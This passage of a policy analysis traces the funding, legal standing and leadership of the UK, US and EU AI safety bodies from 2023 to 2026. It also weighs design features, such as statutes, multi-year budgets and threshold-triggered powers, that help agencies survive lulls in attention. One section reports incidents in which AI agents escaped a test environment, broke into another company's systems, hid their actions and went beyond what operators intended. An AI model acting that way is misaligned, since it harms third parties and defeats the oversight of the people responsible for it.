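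AI safety institutes, like planetary defense, are already cheap by the standards of most governments. In 2024, its most expensive year up to then, planetary defense took about 1.2 percent of NASA's budget. But a low cost does not protect a program by itself, as the end of Project Impact showed.

The advantage most worth copying is the support of a larger organization that wants the work for its own reasons. NASA exists to send spacecraft and people into space, and planetary defense grew fastest when it helped with that. In 2017 NASA abandoned its plan to move an asteroid, which had been the reason for the increase in search funding, but it kept paying for searches at close to the 2014 level. Similarly, a defense ministry deciding whether an AI system is reliable enough to buy could need an institute's tests whether or not the public was worried.

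A host organization also chooses projects to suit its own needs. People have to find a dangerous asteroid before they can deflect it, but NASA flew DART at least five years ahead of the telescope meant to find most of the targets. An AI safety institute inside a defense ministry might likewise have plenty of money for testing weapons and very little for studying dangers the armed forces do not consider their responsibility.

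## How AI safety institutes and regulators have fared since 2023

The oldest AI safety institute is only three years old, but such bodies have already been through two periods of high concern, in 2023 and 2026, and a quieter one in 2025. AI systems kept improving quickly throughout, so the record shows how these bodies cope when politicians lose interest in safety, but not how they would cope if the technology stalled.

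### Founded in a scare

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build expertise in such systems. That November, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the official biography of Nate Burnikell, who was the taskforce's head of safety. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for dangers to national security because the testers would need very sensitive knowledge.

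The United States announced its own institute in the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser, became its first director in February 2024, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release.

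The two governments set up these bodies quickly because they did so without passing a law. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in seven months, far less time than the EU needed for its AI Act. But neither institute could make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

### Less talk of safety in 2025

By early 2025, political interest in AI safety had declined. France called its February summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The new American administration wanted fewer rules, governments were competing for investment, and talk of an AI slowdown may have made the danger seem less urgent.

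Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also gave it a new team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on studying the criminal misuse of AI.

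Kyle's letter suggests that the change of name was not a retreat from the institute's original purpose. In it, he mentioned that AI models might become dangerous without people directing them, and he told the institute to test models wherever they came from. The institute lost some subjects and gained closer ties to the police, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which all had their own reasons to want its work.

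The American institute had a harder year. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on the day he took office, and Kelly left in February. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Even so, the White House's AI plan that July assigned the center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, and in September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

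### What governments built in the quieter months

Britain made its largest single commitment to its AI Security Institute while concern was relatively low. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is £80 million a year if spent evenly over three years. The institute put its funding at £66 million a year on a web page from before August 2026.

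Three years at £66 million a year would have cost £198 million, so most of the £240 million continued existing work and only about £42 million was new. But people who expect neglect would have predicted a cut.

The institute also hired during this time. It had more than 100 technical staff when the web page was written, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes its growth over two years as "from dozens to hundreds of staff". In the second half of 2025, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom the government had promoted to a senior post in the same department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

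In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends in the most advanced AI systems. According to Computer Weekly, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was building the expertise to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". His reasoning is close to the argument for building institutions in quiet periods.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. In September, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, when public debate about AI risk was louder.

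Britain did not give its institute legal powers during this period. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) replied for the government, in *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

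### The UK institute in 2026

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the institute and moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganizations take 12 months, or about three generations of advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

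The institute also changed its leader in August, when Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set it up in 2023, became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Burnikell, the taskforce's former head of safety, became chief strategy officer at the same time. The institute therefore kept some of its early experience, though the reorganization may not have run smoothly. In September Liam Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, complained that the committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting, and that the institute had then suggested a date when members of Parliament were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

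By then AI was frightening people again, particularly AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took steps to hide what they had done. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the House of Commons that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended.

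More money followed quickly, on October 24, when the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute as part of a package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to growing concern after the incidents. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, but the sum is almost three times the roughly £42 million of new money in the 2025 settlement. The institute had kept going through the quiet period and grew faster because of the scare.

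The same package shows how far the government relies on AI companies. It included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. A slump could make such gifts harder to get.

### Access that companies can refuse

More money did not give the institute a right to see new models. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with companies including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. If the report was right, a company refused access while ministers and newspapers were paying close attention,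 so public concern is a weak substitute for a legal right of access.

A parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view. On October 13, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Byrne's committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Four AI companies and the institute gave evidence at the same session, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

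The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18. It praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see models before release or learn about incidents, or settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The committee listed ten gaps in British law and policy:

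- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- No law gives public bodies access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Controls are too weak on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release.
- Companies do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.
- They do not have to report incidents.
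- The government cannot restrict or stop the use of a dangerous model.
- Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
- People harmed by AI have inadequate ways to get compensation.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Most of these gaps would need new legislation to close. None is a shortage of money, although the committee also wanted the government to protect the institute's access to talent. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated material, but they had not used these powers by mid-October. Three years after Bletchley, Britain was much better at finding dangerous flaws in models but hardly more able to act on them.

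### The US center loses two directors

The American center was in much worse shape when the same scare began. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the director of NIST has also been the center's acting director.

The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story does not give a reason. The center's work may well have continued privately, much as Canadian analysts kept reading the news after their managers took control of GPHIN's alerts. But without the reports, outsiders lose both the warnings and the evidence they would need to defend the center's budget.

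On September 29 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 12 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was still $10 million a year, the amount Congress had allowed in 2024. That is about one eighth of what the UK institute receives, according to ABC News. Britain announced an extra £120 million that month, or about $161 million, which would fund the US center for 16 years at that budget.

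The center had more to do, however. The administration asks companies to submit new models for voluntary review before release, and the center is part of that system. After the summer's incidents, Trump also asked the leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check whether they keep to the pact.

### Moving closer to the White House

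In the autumn the center's officials began to answer informally to the White House as well as to the Commerce Department, two former officials told the Associated Press. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an article in The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials around April to help run the center, Michael Kratsios, who leads science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters also relayed that in October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to them.

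Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, or let politics influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. A White House official gave The Information a more practical explanation, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

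By August, White House officials had been involved for months and the center's reports had stopped, which gives the critics' view some support. But the timing does not prove that the officials stopped the reports, and a center that had just lost two directors might have published less anyway. The hopeful view has less support so far, because the center had received no extra money by November. Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, with a larger budget and a minister who attends the Cabinet. A larger appropriation and new public reports for the American center would be good evidence for the hopeful view.

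### The bill to put the US center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed a bill to establish the center in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current amount, and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

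Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than the UK institute's £66 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill, and promised to work on the figure before a full House vote.

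The committee's approval was an early step, since a bill must also pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. An authorization only permits spending. Congress must then appropriate the money separately, which it was slow to do after setting NASA's 2005 asteroid target.

The bill may also become part of a larger dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a wider AI law that would combine the center's legal status with limits on many of those state laws. Supporters of the center who value California's rules would then have to decide whether to accept the limits in order to secure the center's legal status.

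Opposition from AI companies does not seem to be the main obstacle to funding the center. OpenAI has publicly asked for it to get more money and support. A company may prefer one federal tester to different rules in every state, and a tester that cannot give orders poses little threat to its products.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that is a regulator. The European Commission created it in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and by 2025 it had more than 125 staff. Not all of them work on safety, because the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict before Fukushima, since it belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the AI Office at least has a detailed law to enforce.

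In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to explain how companies could comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The rules took effect that August, but for the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them.

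Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from a company, test its models and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules. These powers would fill several of the gaps that the British committee found. But the powers are only a few months old, and an office of this size would struggle to investigate many large companies at once.

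The EU has postponed other parts of the act. Strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the new dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Companies and several governments had also lobbied for relief, arguing that the rules would hold back European AI.

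The delay resembles what Leicht expects during a plateau, when companies argue that weaker rules would restart progress. AI was advancing fast at the time, so companies can evidently make that argument without a plateau. However, the EU kept its rules for the most capable models, and the Commission proposed giving the AI Office more responsibility for systems built on those models.

### Smaller institutes and the international network

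Several other countries followed Britain and the United States with smaller institutes. Canada opened one in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Australia announced its own a year later and gave it A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the first. Canada's funding averages about US$7 million a year and Australia's about US$5 million. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, spends only a little more on its center than Canada does.

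Australia's government also set up its institute in the quieter months. The institute replaced a planned advisory group that was expected to develop mandatory rules for AI, and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, told senators it would advise rather than regulate. So Australia gained some expertise but gave up, at least for now, on a route to binding rules.

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. They have tested models together to learn why their results differ. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Like the British and American bodies, it kept working after dropping "safety" from its name. The network can compare methods, but it cannot force members to publish results, nor can it replace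 staff they lose.

### Does the record fit the cycle?

The table compares the three largest bodies at the dates for which their position is clearest.

| Body and date | Money and staff | Legal basis | Power over companies | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2023–24 | £100 million promised to the taskforce; dozens of staff | Ministers' decision | None | Oliver Ilott |
| UK institute, late 2025 | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Ministers' decision | None | Adam Beaumont (interim) |
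| UK institute, late 2026 | Extra £120 million announced; hundreds of staff | Ministers' decision | None | Henry de Zoete |
| US center, 2024 | Up to $10 million a year | Commerce Department's decision | None | Elizabeth Kelly |
| US center, late 2026 | $10 million a year | Commerce Department's decision; bill in Congress | None | NIST's director (acting) |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | More than 125 staff | AI Act | Rules in force, but no fines | Lucilla Sioli |
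| EU AI Office, since August 2026 | | AI Act | Can demand information, order withdrawals and impose fines | |

The founding of the British and American institutes fits the panic-neglect cycle well, since both governments acted within a year of the alarm over ChatGPT. Their later history fits it less well, because the UK institute gained money and staff in 2025, when the cycle predicts cuts. The US institute lost its director that year and was renamed without the word "safety", but Congress did not cut its small budget.

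The US center had its worst period in 2026, when it lost two directors and stopped publishing in the same months that AI agents were escaping from tests and making headlines. Concern was rising, so fading attention cannot explain these setbacks. The administration knew about the danger but preferred to rely on the companies' promises. Similarly, it remembered COVID-19 but still left the White House pandemic office empty.

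The same alarm therefore produced growth in Britain's institute but very little in the American center. Part of the reason may be that Britain's institute already had hundreds of staff, so ministers knew what an extra £120 million could buy. Obernolte had to withdraw his amendment partly because nobody could say how much the American center needed. British governments can also usually get their budgets through Parliament in weeks, whereas an American agency needs both the president and Congress to agree to its budget. Only a few months have passed since the summer's incidents, so Congress may still respond.

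Scares about AI brought the institutes money but no legal powers. Concern rose, fell and rose again over three years, yet neither the UK institute nor the US center gained any power over companies. The AI Office did, but under a law that the Commission had proposed before the first scare.

The British example is the best evidence so far that an AI safety body can grow in a lull, but growing during an AI slowdown would be harder. When Kyle defended the institute's new remit in February 2025, he pointed to a "clear upward trend" in the AI abilities that matter most for national security. Public attention had dropped, but the institute's own tests kept giving ministers new reasons to fund it. If AI stopped improving, those tests would produce much the same results each year, and the institute would have to justify its budget another way.

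## Design features that help a safety body survive a loss of attention

Legislators can help a safety body survive a lull in attention, for example by writing it into law or funding it for several years at once. Political scientists have measured how some of these protections affect the survival of government bodies, mostly in the United States.

### How long government bodies live

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 bodies in the US executive branch in 1923 and found that 148, about 85 percent, still existed in 1973.

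Lewis (2002) objected in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's sample favored durable agencies because it missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Lewis used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

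Many of these endings were reorganizations. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its functions disappeared with it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The UK institute might count as ended under a strict reading of that rule, since its name, department and list of subjects have all changed, even though it has more staff than ever.

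Lewis then estimated the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Agencies that Congress created were about half as likely to end as those that presidents or departments created. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

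Berry, Burden and Howell reached a similar conclusion about spending programs in *After Enactment* (2010). They tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often ended or restructured them, especially when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them. Both studies measured political turnover rather than public attention, so they are only indirect evidence about lulls. But they suggest that a safety body is at greater risk from a new government that dislikes it than from one that has merely lost interest.

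An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, had argued in 1967 that a government bureau is in most danger when it is new. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 395 agencies, of which 227 ended. They found that the risk started low, peaked between the second and fifth years, and then declined. They argue that politicians need time to discover whether an agency is failing, because they learn mostly from occasional scandals. Politicians also hesitate because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo.

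There is moderate evidence that a safety body's first year is safe. In the analysis that assumes least about the pattern, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the first and fifth years about one time in ten. Still, the UK institute, the US center and the EU AI Office were all between two and about three years old in December 2026. If attention faded soon, they would be near the age when such bodies are most at risk.

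Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large, because closing one costs money at first. If an AI slump caused a recession, governments might therefore be slow to abolish their AI bodies, but they could still cut funding for them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had urged Congress to close a list of agencies, counted 13 that Congress terminated in the mid-1990s and 12 more whose funding fell by at least 10 percent. Those 12 would be counted as successes in studies of agency survival.

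### Which protections lengthened agencies' lives

Congress often tries to shelter an agency from the president. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examined whether this helped 416 agencies last longer. In its model of the natural logarithm of an agency's lifetime, creation by statute, for example, had a coefficient of 0.49, which multiplies the expected lifetime by e^0.49, or about 1.6.

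| Feature | Expected lifetime multiplied by | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Budget request bypasses normal White House review | 4.1 | About 60%, compared with 20% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | About 35%, compared with 25% |
| Limit on how many leaders may belong to one party | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
| Regulatory duties | 2.6 | About 48%, compared with 25% |

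Some of these estimates depend on few cases, since only 39 agencies bypassed the normal budget review and only 23 had a rule on party balance. Congress may also have given the best protection to agencies that already had strong supporters. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and the politics at its founding, but he could not directly measure how much support each agency had.

Lewis argues that Congress ends agencies whose decisions it dislikes. An agency sheltered from the president tends to stay close to what the typical member of Congress wants, so Congress leaves it alone. Being sheltered from the president gives an agency little protection against Congress.

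The clearest example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created by law in 1972 to study the effects of new technology. It is perhaps the closest American precedent for an AI safety institute, since it was a small expert body with no power to give orders. Its board was split evenly between the parties, and the White House did not control its budget. After Republicans won both houses of Congress, they stopped funding it in 1995, though Congress never repealed the law that created it. Republicans said they wanted to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care.

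### Law, money and independence

Establishing a safety body by law mainly stops a president or minister from abolishing it on their own. The law cannot guarantee money, which the Office of Technology Assessment lost, or staff, which the White House pandemic office lacked. It protects the body more if it also sets duties that someone can enforce in court, such as publishing a report by a certain date.

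With funding that lasts several years, a safety body has to defend its budget less often. Fees from companies offer more protection, because cutting the budget then saves taxpayers little, but the companies paying them will want a smaller regulator, as the NRC's experience shows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, was established by statute and gets money from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Even so, its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work in February 2025 and declined to ask for more money. That July, Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

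An endowment is the strongest financial protection. The Heritage Foundation noted that five scholarship programs had received trust funds when they were created and did not need yearly appropriations. If an endowment earned 4 percent a year after inflation, $250 million would cover the US center's current $10 million budget indefinitely. Covering the UK institute's £66 million a year would take £1.65 billion. Few legislatures would give a new body that much money and lose their best means of controlling it, but a smaller reserve could cover a year or two of cuts. Governments could fund the reserve with a levy on AI companies during a boom.

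Independence from ministers helps most when the government dislikes what a body finds. Fixed terms provide only weak independence. Lewis cites research showing that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members had fixed terms. Agencies with a single head were about three times as likely as boards to last 50 years, though boards with both fixed terms and a balance of parties did not have this disadvantage.

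A minister who feels responsible for a safety body will argue for its budget, so a body kept at a distance from ministers loses an advocate. Taiwan's and South Korea's disease agencies did well in 2020 without such distance, and the UK institute also grew without it. A testing institute's most valuable independence may be the narrow right to publish findings and warn other governments without permission. Canada's disease analysts lost that right, and their alerts almost stopped.

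### Duties, sponsors and goals

Routine duties protect a safety body if people outside it would quickly notice if they stopped. The US government pays for CVE, a public catalog of software flaws that security teams around the world use to identify what they need to fix. In April 2025 the nonprofit that runs the catalog warned that its contract would expire the next day. Very few voters had heard of CVE, but security specialists could not easily do without it. They protested, and the government extended the contract within hours.

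*Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) makes a similar argument about four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Three ended, including the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to the active network of groups around it. Four cases are weak evidence, though, and the endowment still lost almost 40 percent of its budget in 1996. Having users also doesn't protect a service if they can do nothing about losing it, as with Canada's disease alerts.

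An AI safety institute could make itself useful in the same way as CVE. Government departments could require its test results before buying an AI system, and insurers could ask for them before covering one. This testing would continue in a slowdown, since organizations would still buy AI even if it stopped improving. However, routine work for paying users could crowd out research on rarer and more serious risks.

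A safety body with several sponsors is more likely to survive a single minister's change of mind. Having several sponsors worked for AI researchers during the AI winters, when they could move between military, commercial and university funding. But sponsors can disagree or leave the work to each other, as the poor coordination between the White House and the Commerce Department over the US center suggests. One sponsor therefore needs a clear duty to keep the body running.

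A measurable goal, such as NASA's target for finding asteroids, lets a body show progress when nothing has gone wrong, but it can also lead officials to do whatever raises the number. An institute that promised to test 90 percent of new models could meet its target by testing many of them superficially, or by leaving out the few that were hardest to access. The institute would do better to publish how deeply it tested each model and what the model's developer refused to show.

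### Keeping specialists

None of these protections is worth much if the experts leave. An illustrative example shows how fast that can happen. Suppose an institute has 200 staff and loses 15 percent of them each year. Then

next year's staff = 0.85 × this year's staff + hires.

| Hires a year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 145 | 123 | 0 |
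| 10 | 180 | 163 | 149 | 67 |
| 30 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If the institute froze hiring, it would lose more than a third of its staff in three years without dismissing anyone. With ten hires a year the decline would be slower, but staff would eventually settle at 10 / 0.15, or about 67. To return to 200 within a year of a three-year freeze, the institute would have to recruit about 96 people in that year, more than three times the usual number.

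The institute can also lose experience while its headcount stays the same. With 30 hires a year it would stay at 200 staff, but if new and old staff left at the same rate, only 123 of the original team would remain after three years. The other 77 would have less than three years' experience there.

Fewer staff might leave during an AI slump, because companies would be hiring less. If departures fell to 8 percent a year, the institute would still have about 156 staff after a three-year hiring freeze, and 16 hires a year would keep it at 200. A slump is therefore a good time to recruit, if the institute still has the permission and money.

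A safety body's ability to recruit and keep experts depends on its pay and hiring rules. The bill to put the US center into law limits the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, and Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor did not yet know what the right number was. Special hiring and pay powers help only if managers use them, and the NRC hardly used those it gained in 2024. A legislature could require an institute to report its vacancies and departures every year, so that outsiders would notice a decline before a crisis exposed it.

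### Publishing results

Regular publication lets outsiders see whether a body is still working. It is most useful on a fixed schedule, because people then notice when a report is missing. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures, but the bureau still released the next month's figures on the planned date.

Publishing findings also makes enemies. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which studied farming for the US government, annoyed members of Congress by forecasting cotton prices they did not like, and its survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other agencies, as Lewis recounts. An AI safety institute that published unwelcome results about a powerful company would run a similar risk.

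### Powers that grow when a threshold is crossed

Legislators who doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify strict rules could still agree to powers that take effect only if it becomes that dangerous. Leicht fears that a plateau in AI progress will end while politicians are paying attention to other issues. These powers would help in that case, because nobody would have to pass a new law when progress resumed.

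The EU's AI Act already extends safety duties to more companies without another vote. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. As companies train larger models, more of them come under these duties. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead the office to test it.

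Holden Karnofsky proposed thresholds based on what models can do in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In one example, if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily access that ability. Karnofsky mainly described promises by companies, but he expected that governments could later turn them into rules.

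A law could apply the same idea to a safety body's own powers. Parliament could, for example, give the UK institute a right to examine any new model before release, but have that right take effect only when the institute's published tests show that models can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack without human help. The law could also provide extra money from a reserve at the same time, because the institute would need enough staff to use its new power.

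Choosing the threshold is difficult. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had such strict conditions that it paid out for COVID-19 only after the disease had spread around the world. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but better algorithms allow developers to reach the same ability with less computing power. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but companies may control access to the models, and people will dispute the results when a lot of money depends on them. A legislature could reduce these problems by letting either measure activate the powers. It would also have to protect the team that takes the measurements, since without them nobody would know when the threshold had been crossed.

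### The costs of protection

Design features that protect a safety body can also preserve one that no longer deserves protection. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the nation's waterways, because "transportation should be no political football." As president in the 1940s, he called transport policy incoherent and supported a single department under presidential control. Lewis uses the story to argue that each decision to insulate an agency may be sensible, but together these decisions leave presidents with a government they cannot manage.

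Industry can also capture a protected body. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' routes and fares from 1938, and for 40 years it let no new major airline enter the market. This gave established airlines stability at their passengers' expense. AI companies might likewise welcome a permanent safety body whose tests were too expensive for smaller rivals. A body could also keep testing for familiar dangers after a new kind of AI brought different ones.

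Sunset clauses, which end a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, are the usual remedy for agencies that outlive their purpose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports them, arguing that businesses close when customers stop buying, while the federal government has no structured way to end such agencies. When Congress began to deregulate the airlines in 1978, it used a sunset clause to schedule the Civil Aeronautics Board to close by 1985. The board closed on schedule, and the separate agencies responsible for air safety stayed open.

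Sunset clauses are riskier when attention is low, because a useful law can lapse if nobody finds time to renew it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about attacks, had a ten-year limit. It expired in September 2025 during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft law that would extend the act through 2035. The same draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. A time limit is more suitable there, since states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing.

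The important choice is whether a safety body continues or ends when officials do nothing. PREDICT, the American program that searched for animal viruses, ended because officials let it expire. A legislature could instead require an independent review of an AI safety body every few years but let the body continue unless legislators voted to close it. Individual rules and tests could expire sooner, which would force the body to update them. One reason to treat the body differently from its rules is that, as Carpenter and Lewis point out, an agency is almost impossible to recreate once a government has ended it.

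### How exposed the AI bodies are

| Feature | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | None | None, but a bill has passed a House committee | AI Act |
| Secure money | Settlement for several years | Yearly appropriation | Part of the EU's seven-year budget |
| Independence | Ministers control it | Commerce Department controls it, with growing White House influence | Part of the European Commission |
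| Duties others rely on | Tests for ministers and security agencies | Voluntary reviews of new models | Enforcing the AI Act |
| Specialist staff | Hundreds of staff | Small, with an acting head | More than 125 staff in 2025, some working on other subjects |
| Published results | Yes | Stopped by August 2026 | Too early to judge |

The EU AI Office would be the hardest to abolish. Its legal powers belong to the Commission, which could reorganize the office but would still have to enforce the AI Act. Changing the act requires agreement from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the office has enough powers and resources. In a lull, the office would be more likely to keep its powers but use them less, as the NRC did before the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Legislators could also weaken the act under pressure,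 as the delay to the rules for high-risk systems suggests.

The UK institute is more exposed, because ministers could close it or change its purpose without a vote in Parliament. A statute would protect it less than one would in the United States. Lewis cites an argument that legal structures protect policies poorly in two-party parliamentary systems, where a new majority can easily change the law. Politicians there do better to spread a policy's benefits widely and organize the people who gain from it. The institute's closer ties to the police and the security services are a step in that direction. In an AI slowdown, it would probably be most at risk at the end of its current funding settlement, when it would have to argue for its budget again.

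The US center would be the most exposed of the three. It has little money, no statute and no recent public reports for its defenders to cite. Its acting head, Arvind Raman, also runs all of NIST (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). But federal testing has supporters in both parties. The center's bill has a Republican sponsor, and in October the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published an AI framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

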